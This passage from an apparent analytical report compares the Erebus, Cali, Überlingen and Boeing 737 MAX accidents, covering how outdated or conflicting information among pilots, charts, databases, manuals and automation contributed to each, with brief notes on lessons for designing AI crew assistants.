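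Collins seems to have drawn one himself. His widow testified that he spread out maps on a table and worked on them for up to two hours the night before the flight. One daughter saw him using a ruler or other measuring equipment, and he told both daughters that the aircraft would fly down McMurdo Sound. He took along an atlas with a detailed map of the area. The atlas was never found, so that he plotted a line is an inference, but Mahon considered it beyond dispute.

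### A correction that nobody announced

The change began with Captain Simpson, who had attended the same briefing and flew the trip on 14 November. He compared the coordinates with a topographical map and saw that the waypoint lay well to the west of the base. Back in New Zealand, he told Captain Johnson, a manager in flight operations, that the waypoint was about 27 miles from the TACAN, a military navigation beacon at the base. He suggested telling crews about the distance but did not call it an error.

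Johnson testified that he took this as a suggestion to move the waypoint to the TACAN. He said he thought the waypoint was only 10 minutes of longitude away, or 2.1 miles, and that so small a change was not worth mentioning to the crew. Mahon rejected the 2.1-mile explanation as concocted after the accident. About six hours before departure, staff entered 166°58′ into the ground computer. This moved the waypoint by 2°10′, or roughly 27 miles, and nobody told Collins.

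By the time the aircraft took off, the destination appeared in different places as follows:

| Where the route appeared | Destination or track |
|---|---|
| Charts and slide at the briefing | Down McMurdo Sound |
| Commentary at the briefing | Straight to the base, past Erebus |
| Flight plan shown at the briefing | 164°48′ east, in the Sound |
| Flight plan issued on the morning of the flight | 166°58′ east, at the base |
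| The aircraft's navigation computer | 166°58′ east, at the base |
| Flight plan radioed to the US controllers | The word "McMurdo", without coordinates |

Crews on these unscheduled flights typed the waypoints into the aircraft's computer by hand, so the pilots entered the new longitude themselves, as one changed number in a column of coordinates. Their newest document agreed with the computer, but both differed from the older papers and the line in the atlas.

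The controllers were no better informed, because they had plotted the western coordinates from an earlier flight plan and took the name without coordinates to mean the same point. The airline's staff said the coordinates were missing because a symbol had been typed in the wrong column, but Mahon concluded that somebody had left them out on purpose.

Near Ross Island, Collins found a gap in the cloud and descended through it in two wide circles. He then reconnected the autopilot to the stored route and levelled off at 1,500 feet, beneath a low layer of cloud. In his atlas that route ran over flat ice, but the aircraft was flying straight at the mountain. Although the air was clear, the white slope ahead blended into the white cloud above it, an illusion called whiteout, and nobody on the flight deck saw the ground rising. With 26 miles left to the waypoint, Collins decided to climb away. The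 ground proximity warning came six and a half seconds before impact.

The computer worked properly throughout, and its position error of 3.1 miles was within tolerance. Its distance readout would have supported the crew's mistake, because a point 26 miles from the end of the plotted line is in the middle of the Sound. But the longitude readout was about two degrees away from that line, and a pilot who compared it with the map would have found the discrepancy.

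The crew also had weaker clues. The base's radar never detected the aircraft, the distance-measuring equipment did not lock on to the TACAN, and the crew could barely make contact by VHF radio. All three need a clear line of sight, and the mountain was in the way. But equipment also fails for ordinary reasons, so a crew who were sure of their position had no strong reason to suspect a mountain.

### The descent or the unannounced change

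Chippendale gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to see, when the crew were not certain of their position. The airline's minimum altitude was 16,000 feet until the aircraft had passed the base. After that it was 6,000 feet, but only in good visibility and within a specified sector. Chippendale also recorded the misleading maps, the 14-month error and the failure to tell the crew, but he found no evidence that the old coordinates had misled them.

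The New Zealand Royal Commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahon listed ten factors, each necessary for the crash, but held that the dominant cause was the airline's changing the computer track without telling the crew. He blamed incompetent administration more than individuals and cleared the pilots entirely. He gave little weight to the altitude limits. Flights had gone sightseeing at 1,500 to 3,000 feet since 1977 with the airline's knowledge, and the briefing officer had told crews they could descend to any height the US controllers approved.

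The chief inspector and Mahon disagreed partly over the word "cause". According to the government history site NZHistory, the chief inspector used "probable cause" for the last thing that made the accident inevitable, while Mahon was looking for a factor that operated from before take-off until impact. The chief inspector agreed at the inquiry that the crew had been mistaken about where their route led, so the two were closer on the facts than their conclusions suggest. But he still maintained that the captain had the means to establish his position and should have used them.

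The inspector's view that the crew were uncertain, and the flight engineers increasingly alarmed, relies on a cockpit recording that several laboratories struggled to transcribe. erebus.co.nz's *The CVR Transcript Controversy* disputes the official transcript. Mahon's account also better explains why an experienced captain would rejoin a stored route at low level, which makes sense only if he believed he knew where it went. Yet the minimum altitude was the only protection that did not depend on having the right longitude. The aircraft would have been safe on either route at 16,000 feet, but by 1979 the airline had let that protection lapse in practice.

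The courts did not choose between the two accounts. Air New Zealand challenged Mahon's accusation that its witnesses had told "an orchestrated litany of lies" and his order that the airline pay $150,000 towards the inquiry. Cooke, Richardson and colleagues stated in *Judgments of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand* that the court could not rule on the causes of the disaster. The court did find that the accusation was outside Mahon's jurisdiction and breached natural justice, as the *Press* reported in *Lord Diplock to chair hearing* (1983).

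The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal in October 1983 (NZPA, *Privy Council dismisses Mahon appeal*). According to a summary by LawLink (2020), the judges rejected the idea of a planned deception but recorded that airline staff had admitted a series of "inexcusable blunders". They also noted that nobody had challenged the finding that cleared the two pilots of negligence.

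### One letter for two beacons

At Erebus, the pilots did not know about a change to the route in the navigation computer. No such change preceded the Cali accident. On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, struck a mountain while approaching Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronáutica Civil, published its accident report in 1996.

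The crew had planned to fly past the airport and land from the south. The controller, who had no radar, offered them a straight-in approach from the north, and they accepted because the flight was about two hours late. They had to descend quickly while preparing an unfamiliar approach, which started at a radio beacon called Tulua and led past another, Rozo, just short of the runway.

When the controller cleared the flight to Cali, the crew entered a direct course to the Cali beacon. The flight computer then removed every intermediate point from the display, including Tulua, where the controller wanted the crew to report. They searched for Tulua for a while, then decided to steer for Rozo.

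Their chart gave Rozo's identifier as "R". One of the pilots typed R, and the computer displayed a list of beacons with that identifier, starting with the nearest. Rozo was not on the list. The first entry was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, 132 miles east-north-east of Cali. The pilot selected it, and the autopilot began a left turn towards the mountains.

The Rozo and Romeo beacons both transmitted the letter R on the same frequency. This causes little trouble on paper charts, because each beacon appears on the chart for its own area. A navigation database covers the whole country, so the two need different identifiers. Under the industry's coding convention, Romeo got the letter R because it served the larger city. The suppliers stored Rozo under its full name, so the pilot had to type all four letters to select it. Jeppesen supplied both the chart and the navigation data.

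The chart and the database were both current and both put Rozo in the right place, but they labelled it differently, the chart for a human reader and the database for the machine. The mismatch was therefore in encoding, not version, and each 28-day database update would have reproduced it.

The wrong entry alone did not have to be fatal. American's procedures required the pilot making such a change to get the other pilot's approval before it took effect, and the investigators found that he had not done so. The crew noticed that the aircraft was turning the wrong way, tried to work out where they were, and steered back to the right. By then they had left the valley that leads to the airport, and they had been descending the whole time. The ground proximity warning sounded about 13 seconds before impact. The crew applied full power and pulled up but left the speed brakes extended. According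 to the investigators, the aircraft might have cleared the mountain if the crew had retracted the brakes promptly.

All four probable causes in the Colombian report concern the crew. The pilots planned and flew the approach poorly, continued it despite many warning signs, lost track of the terrain and the beacons, and failed to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The investigators listed the different naming conventions and the disappearing waypoints only as contributing factors. In 2000, a US jury assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell, which made the flight computer.

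Baxter and colleagues classify mismatches between pilots and automation by whether they are real or only perceived, and by whether the pilots detect them. They stress that pilots must notice a mismatch while they can still diagnose it and recover. Erebus was a real mismatch that the crew did not recognise. At Cali the crew did detect that something was wrong, but the continuing descent left them little time to find out what.

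Baxter and colleagues also recommend letting pilots choose entries from a list, so they don't have to remember the correct format. But as the Cali accident shows, a pilot can still select the wrong item from a list of valid entries, particularly when the right one is missing.

### Checks that could have exposed the difference

The version check proposed in the 2018 study would probably have found no problem on either aircraft. At Erebus, the computer and the pilots' flight plan both had the airline's latest coordinates. At Cali, the chart and the database were both current.

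On the morning of the Erebus flight, it would have been useful to compare the new flight plan with the one from the briefing, or to plot the new coordinates on a map. Simpson had shown two weeks earlier that plotting worked. A spoken warning would have been simpler. According to *Vital words missed*, PA's 1980 news report on the inquiry, a lawyer suggested that the words "Watch McMurdo change co-ordinates" would probably have averted the crash. The airline's flight dispatch officer accepted that this was possible.

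Checking the flight plan for internal consistency on the day of the accident would have falsely reassured the crew. The airline's navigators told the inquiry that the correct leg from Cape Hallett had a heading of 188.9° and a length of 337 miles, while the leg to the western waypoint required 191° and 343 miles. Nobody amended the plan's heading and distance when the longitude changed in 1978, so comparing them with the coordinates then could have revealed the original error. By the morning of the accident, the coordinates matched the heading and distance much better.

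The DC-10's conventional computer had correct data by then, and the danger came from correcting an error that the crew had based their plans on. An AI crew member that briefs pilots at the gate on changes should therefore cover routes as well as procedures.

Chippendale recommended that someone independently check every entry in a computer that stores flight plans, and that dispatch officers attend the first briefing of each season. Attending would have helped the officers, who handled late changes, understand what the crews had learned. He also wanted civil flights to use the military approach down the Sound. Air New Zealand never resumed its Antarctic sightseeing flights.

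At Cali the crew could have compared the direction and distance of the selected beacon with the chart before accepting the new course. This would have shown at once that Romeo was the wrong beacon. A manual on satellite-era navigation from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now calls for a similar comparison before certain approaches. Crews must use the chart to check the order of the waypoints and whether the tracks and distances are reasonable, and must not fly the procedure if they doubt the stored version. The check is quick, but the crew of flight 965 were already behind with their preparation when they needed it.

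After the accident, the Colombian investigators called for charts and databases to use matching information. Jeppesen's charts now print database identifiers in square brackets, so a pilot can see what to type. The larger change came in 2000, when the FAA ordered airliners to carry terrain awareness equipment. This compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, and can warn of a mountain ahead much earlier than older systems, which mainly sensed the ground directly below. It could help in either kind of accident because it works regardless of why the aircraft is in the wrong place, but it adds another database that somebody has to keep current.

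Charts and databases still differ, and the FAA's *Instrument Procedures Handbook* warns pilots about inconsistencies between them, including differences in names. FAA guidance also accepts differences of up to three degrees between a course on the chart and the same course on the display, because manufacturers apply different values for magnetic variation. Pilots therefore learn that small disagreements are normal, and they have to judge when one is large enough to matter. European rules require airlines to distribute current, unaltered databases promptly to every aircraft that needs them, but distribution alone does not inform pilots of what has changed.

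Duplicate identifiers also remain in use. On 28 August 2023 a British air traffic control computer stopped its automatic processing of flight plans after it received one with two waypoints, about 4,000 nautical miles apart, that were both called DVL. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. The computer, a conventional system, shut down because it could not resolve the ambiguity safely. The flight computer at Cali had resolved a similar ambiguity in advance, using a rule that the crew could not see on their chart.

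It is hard to estimate how often chart and database disagree in ways that matter. Pilots can report discrepancies voluntarily, but only if they notice them, and nobody on board noticed the one at Erebus.

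## Überlingen: when the collision-avoidance system and the flight manual gave different rules

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL Boeing 757 freighter near the town of Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Unlike the crews at Erebus and Cali, who were wrong about where their aircraft were heading, both crews knew where they were and had each other's aircraft in sight. Their rules differed on whether to obey the collision-avoidance system or an air traffic controller.

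The collision-avoidance system was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs them to climb or descend. It follows fixed rules and contains no AI. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found no sign of a malfunction in either aircraft's unit. The accident details below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

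### How TCAS separates two aircraft

TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of other aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the reply time to calculate distance and a directional antenna to find direction. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before that point, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to change height.

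If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The commands are chosen to keep the flight paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft normally descends. Near Überlingen both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was 25 or 50 feet lower, so TCAS commanded it to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

The collision-avoidance system cannot move the controls, so its calculation assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews do so, the vertical gap grows by 50 feet per second (2 × 1,500 ÷ 60). If one crew ignores the command and stays level, the gap grows by 25 feet per second. If one crew does the opposite of its command at the same rate, both aircraft climb or descend together and the gap does not grow, even though the other crew obeyed.

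In 2002, TCAS did not automatically send its commands to controllers. Pilots had to report them by radio, and until they did, a controller could unknowingly order the opposite manoeuvre.

### The last 50 seconds

The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command, and the pilot he was supervising flew the aircraft from the left. A third pilot sat behind them and had no duties on this flight.

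| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
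| 33 | The third pilot in the Tupolev says, "It says climb." The instructor replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again. |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing, and the captain complies. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it. |
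| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The third pilot again points out the command, but the aircraft keeps descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. He began speaking only seven seconds before the TCAS command, but by the time it came, the instructor had ordered a descent and the pilot had started it. The controller's second call ended the crew's discussion. He also said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, ahead and to the left, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

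The third pilot followed crew resource management by speaking up when he saw something wrong, but he had no official role and did not press the point. The investigators thought the instructor's abrupt decision might have discouraged the others from objecting.

### What the crews had learned

The Boeing's airline based its TCAS course on FAA guidance. Its operations manual required pilots to start the commanded manoeuvre immediately and never to fly opposite to the command. They could disregard a command only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain they did not need to change course. Both pilots had passed a test and practised in a simulator, but their exercises never included a controller ordering the opposite of a TCAS command.

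The Tupolev's flight manual contained conflicting guidance on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. One passage described lookout and the correct execution of controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS command. A table listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. The controller ordered a descent while TCAS commanded a climb, so the crew could not follow both passages. The BFU interpreted the manual as giving the controller the highest priority.

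Training had not settled the question either. The Russian course scheduled 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice in an aircraft on the ground, but the airline had no simulator with TCAS. According to the airline, neither pilot had experienced a TCAS event in flight. Russia did not require the system, so the airline installed it only in aircraft that flew to regions where it was mandatory. The pilots' instructions for using it came from a Russian manual and training programme.

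The international rules were no clearer. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their best judgement. ICAO warned against flying opposite to a TCAS command, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide, which both airlines drew on, called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, though it also told pilots to follow the commands. In a 1998 leaflet, the European aviation authorities advised pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. But the leaflet did not bind either airline, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to the group that issued it. The BFU listed the regulations among the causes of the collision, calling them "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

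Russia's right-of-way rule differed again. When two aircraft converged at the same height, a pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend, and one who saw it on the right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the rule would have required each crew to do the opposite of its TCAS command. However, German rules applied, and the investigators concluded that right-of-way rules had no practical significance in the accident.

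### Software that worked as designed

Specialists at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, ran three simulations of the encounter using different data. They confirmed that TCAS had issued its warnings and commands as designed, and that the first commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also judged that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. However, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

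The designers of TCAS had decided in advance whose commands took priority, as Alves and colleagues recommend. They gave priority to TCAS because the system makes sense only if its commands override the controller's. But the Tupolev's flight manual did not state this clearly, and as a result the two crews followed different rules.

Both computers tracked the Tupolev's descent, but they responded with stronger commands in the same directions as before. The Tupolev had started down first and was probably slightly lower by then, so "increase descent" brought the Boeing closer to it.

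The installed software, version 7, could reverse its commands, telling the climbing aircraft to descend and the descending one to climb. To prevent frequent reversals, which would have cost pilots' trust, its designers had set four conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first command.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction.
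- Reversing would produce a larger gap at the closest point than the original commands, and one of more than 100 feet.

The two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed too close in height for TCAS to reverse its commands. Engineers had already developed a change, CP 112, that would have allowed a reversal. EUROCONTROL found that with this change TCAS would have reversed its commands, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed their new command.

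Designers of an AI crew member could make a similar mistake, although TCAS is far simpler than any AI crew member yet proposed. If a machine's plan depends on how the pilot responds, the sentence in the manual that prescribes the response is effectively part of the system, and somebody would have to check it whenever the manual or the machine changes.

### The control centre

The aircraft should never have come close enough to trigger TCAS. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that part of German airspace, and one controller was handling all its traffic while his colleague rested. Management had tolerated this night-time practice for years. The controller was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen took up much of his attention. He ordered the descent a minute too late to keep the Tupolev and the Boeing properly separated.

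Technicians were also changing the centre's systems that night. They had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own system had raised an alarm, tried eleven times to call Zurich but could not get through.

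The Zurich controller did not know that the visual alert was off, so his knowledge of his equipment was also out of date. The centre had issued written notices about the work, and the duty roster allowed ten minutes a day for reading them. Neither controller on the night shift had read the notices, but reading them would not have told him that the alert was off, because they did not explain how the work would affect the equipment.

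The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command as the immediate causes. The deeper causes were the poor integration of TCAS into aviation's rules and two staffing failures by the Zurich management. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the report's widest criticism was of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

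A second controller would probably have prevented this collision, but TCAS is meant for when air traffic control has already failed, so the rules for using it have to work then. Those rules deserve considerable weight in analysing the collision, because a different mistake by controllers had led to the same conflict of commands in an incident in Japan the year before.

### The warning from Japan

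On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, almost collided near the city of Yaizu. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the incident began when a busy trainee controller gave an instruction to the wrong aircraft. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (EUROCONTROL, ACAS II Bulletin, 2022), the 747 was climbing through the DC-10's altitude of 37,000 feet when a controller told it to descend. At the same moment, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

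The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS. The 747's captain could see the other aircraft and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. He also believed that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. Both aircraft descended towards each other until, at the last moment, the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew dived more steeply. The aircraft carried 677 people between them and missed each other by an estimated 130 feet. The sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people in the 747. If the 747's crew had followed its first TCAS command, it would have been at 37,800 feet when they passed, well above the descending DC-10.

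The collision over Germany came 17 months later. In the meantime, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), the Japanese investigators had issued an interim report asking the government to review communication between pilots and controllers, consider how it trained controllers, and study how pilots react to collision warnings. None of these recommendations covered which command a pilot should obey. Japan Airlines changed its procedures to put TCAS first, but this helped only its own pilots. After the German collision, according to Fullbrook, the investigators were preparing to ask ICAO for an international rule.

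An earlier request might still have come too late for the Tupolev's crew. The rule would have reached them only if ICAO had adopted it, the Russian authorities and the airline had put it into their manuals, and instructors had taught it, all within 17 months. But the airline would at least have had a clear text to copy.

### Changing the rule and the software

In October 2002, before finishing its report, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite. ICAO amended its procedures after the two events. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, pilots must now follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft is no longer a reason to disobey, because pilots can rarely judge its movement correctly at high speed and altitude.

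The main software repair was TCAS version 7.1, which can reverse its commands when both aircraft keep moving in the same vertical direction, as at Yaizu and Überlingen. The original design relied on both crews obeying, but version 7.1 can direct a crew that obeys away from an aircraft whose crew does not. European rules gave airlines until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision, to install it in existing aircraft.

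Version 7.1 also changed the wording of a command. In earlier versions, "adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend less steeply, but some climbed or descended more steeply instead. The new command, "level off, level off", states the required result. Such a change requires updating the pilots' training as well as the computer, though the new wording is largely self-explanatory.

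### How often pilots comply

A clear rule has not made pilots comply reliably. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) assessed pilots' responses to collision-avoidance commands for EUROCONTROL, using radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's summary covering nine million flight hours, classed only 38% of commands as followed. In 58%, the crew either did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. The results were markedly better 12 seconds after the command, but pilots were still failing to fly almost a third of the commands correctly.

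Responses opposite to the command are the most dangerous, and accounts of the study differ on how common they were. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share at 34% of all commands. FlightGlobal gives 22%, apparently for "climb" and "descend" alone, and reports that about half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed for these two commands.

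An earlier EUROCONTROL project, the *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017), led to a much lower estimate, with about 11% of commands not followed. It included a survey of pilots, who may well count a late or gentle climb as compliance when the radar analysis does not. The radar figures are probably the better guide to what aircraft do. But they do not mean that most commands end in danger, since many incorrect responses are too weak rather than in the wrong direction.

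SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Outdated knowledge may explain some cases. In SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in events where the crew did not follow the command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The other 95% had some, so most of the problem must have other causes, perhaps the quality of the training or surprise.

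Better training can help. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs. A training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Manufacturers have also reduced what the pilot has to do. Airbus, for example, offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the flight director, the display that guides a pilot flying by hand. In Pritchett and Fleming's runs, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

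## The Boeing 737 MAX: when a design change did not reach the pilots

Most pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had never heard of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that could push the nose down without a command from the crew. The crews at Überlingen, by contrast, all knew that their aircraft carried TCAS, although they had conflicting rules for it. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. MCAS follows fixed rules and contains no AI, so any lesson for an AI crew member is again an analogy.

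### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing developed the MAX from the 737 Next Generation (NG) to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large for the old position under the wing, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The nose tended to rise further, bringing the aircraft closer to a stall. In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, the control column also took less force to pull as the pilot drew it back.

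Boeing's remedy was MCAS, which turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the original version activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees.

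The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the delivered version worked:

1. The pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, and the angle of attack from one sensor exceeds a threshold.
2. MCAS turns the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. The pilots can stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels.
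4. If the reading is still too high five seconds after they release the switches, MCAS lowers the nose again.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, so two full activations could add up to 5 degrees if the pilots did not trim back.

### Who knew about the change

Knowledge of MCAS thinned out on its way from the engineers to the cockpit. Before the first crash, it stood roughly as follows:

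| Group | What they knew about MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing's test pilots | They had tried it in the simulator and in flight, and one had reported that it worked against his trim inputs. |
| Boeing's safety analysts | They reassessed it after the 2016 change and kept the same hazard rating. |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | He approved it without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. |
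| FAA certification staff | They knew it existed, and some saw the stronger version in test flights, but several documents described only the original. |
| FAA officials who set pilot training | They had a description of the original version and agreed to leave it out of the manual. |
| Southwest Airlines | Boeing had shown it two slides about the original version in 2014. |
| Airline pilots | Most knew nothing. |

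Much of the loss can be traced to the cost of training. The FAA grades the training pilots need for a new variant on a scale from A to E. Level A can consist of reading a bulletin and Level B of taking a computer course with a test, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to qualify on the MAX with no more than 16 hours of Level B training.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

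Boeing's programme leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS at about 8:00 on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 the 737's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA, asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual because it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fit the old version better than the one approved that morning. The FAA official, who had not heard about the change, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the change, and a US jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. In January 2017 Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX for pilots.

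The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The review panel, which came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, also found that Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents as MCAS changed.

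Boeing told the House committee that it had never hidden MCAS and that its employees had described it to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers many times, by name and as a new system. Even if that is true, the people who set the training could have lacked the latest version, because the FAA received the information in fragments, spread across groups that had little contact with each other, and nobody had to check that the latest version had reached them.

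Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so the report's judgements of Boeing's motives deserve some caution. But its account of how the information got lost relies largely on Boeing's emails, and the technical review, which the FAA set up, reached similar conclusions.

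The 2016 change was easy to miss because it only raised the limits of a function that the documents already mentioned. Retraining could similarly make an AI crew member act in more situations, or more forcefully, while its name and its entry in the manual stayed the same. A check for new functions would not detect this, so somebody would have to compare what the old and new versions can do.

### Flying the MAX with a model of the NG

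Pilots who moved from the NG to the MAX kept a mental model that was partly wrong for the new aircraft, and the differences course did not correct the errors. On both aircraft, speed trim moves the stabiliser automatically, and a wheel beside the pilot's knee turns as it does so. NG pilots were used to seeing this. The Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

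Pulling back on the column also had a different effect on the MAX. On the NG, it interrupts electric nose-down trim, so pilots can instinctively stop an unwanted movement. Boeing disabled this interruption for MCAS because pilots would be pulling back in the manoeuvres MCAS was designed for. A pilot who relied on the old reflex would therefore not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down.

MAX pilots also had reason to expect an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing intended every aircraft to have this alert, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked it. Boeing had identified the problem by August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It prepared a notice for the airlines, but the House committee found that Boeing never sent it. The Lion Air aircraft was one of those without the alert. The crew who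 flew it the day before the accident therefore had no alert to report, and the mechanics had no prompt to carry out the one repair procedure that would have fixed the fault.

Leveson's distinction between designers' and operators' models of a system applies here, but the designers' own models also differed. In June 2016 one Boeing engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was false. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately.

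### The assumption in the safety assessment

Before certification, a manufacturer has to rate how serious each possible failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. This is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB explains that the rating depended on how the pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and would trim against it at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with its own checklist.

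FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. The expected reaction time was about four seconds. According to the House committee, the technical review looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would, and observed how the pilots responded. But they did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The test pilots therefore had only the stabiliser movement to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the crew.

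Boeing had a warning from its own tests in November 2012. One pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with the simulated MCAS failure in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds, too late to keep the aircraft from flying too fast, and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer who reported this asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should choose the highest hazard rating because some would not. Boeing kept the lower rating and repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that Boeing ever told the FAA.

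One slow reaction by one pilot, during a demanding turn and with the early version of MCAS, is weak evidence of how airline crews would react. It still deserved some weight, because a test pilot assessing this failure would probably react faster than an airline pilot who meets it unprepared just after take-off.

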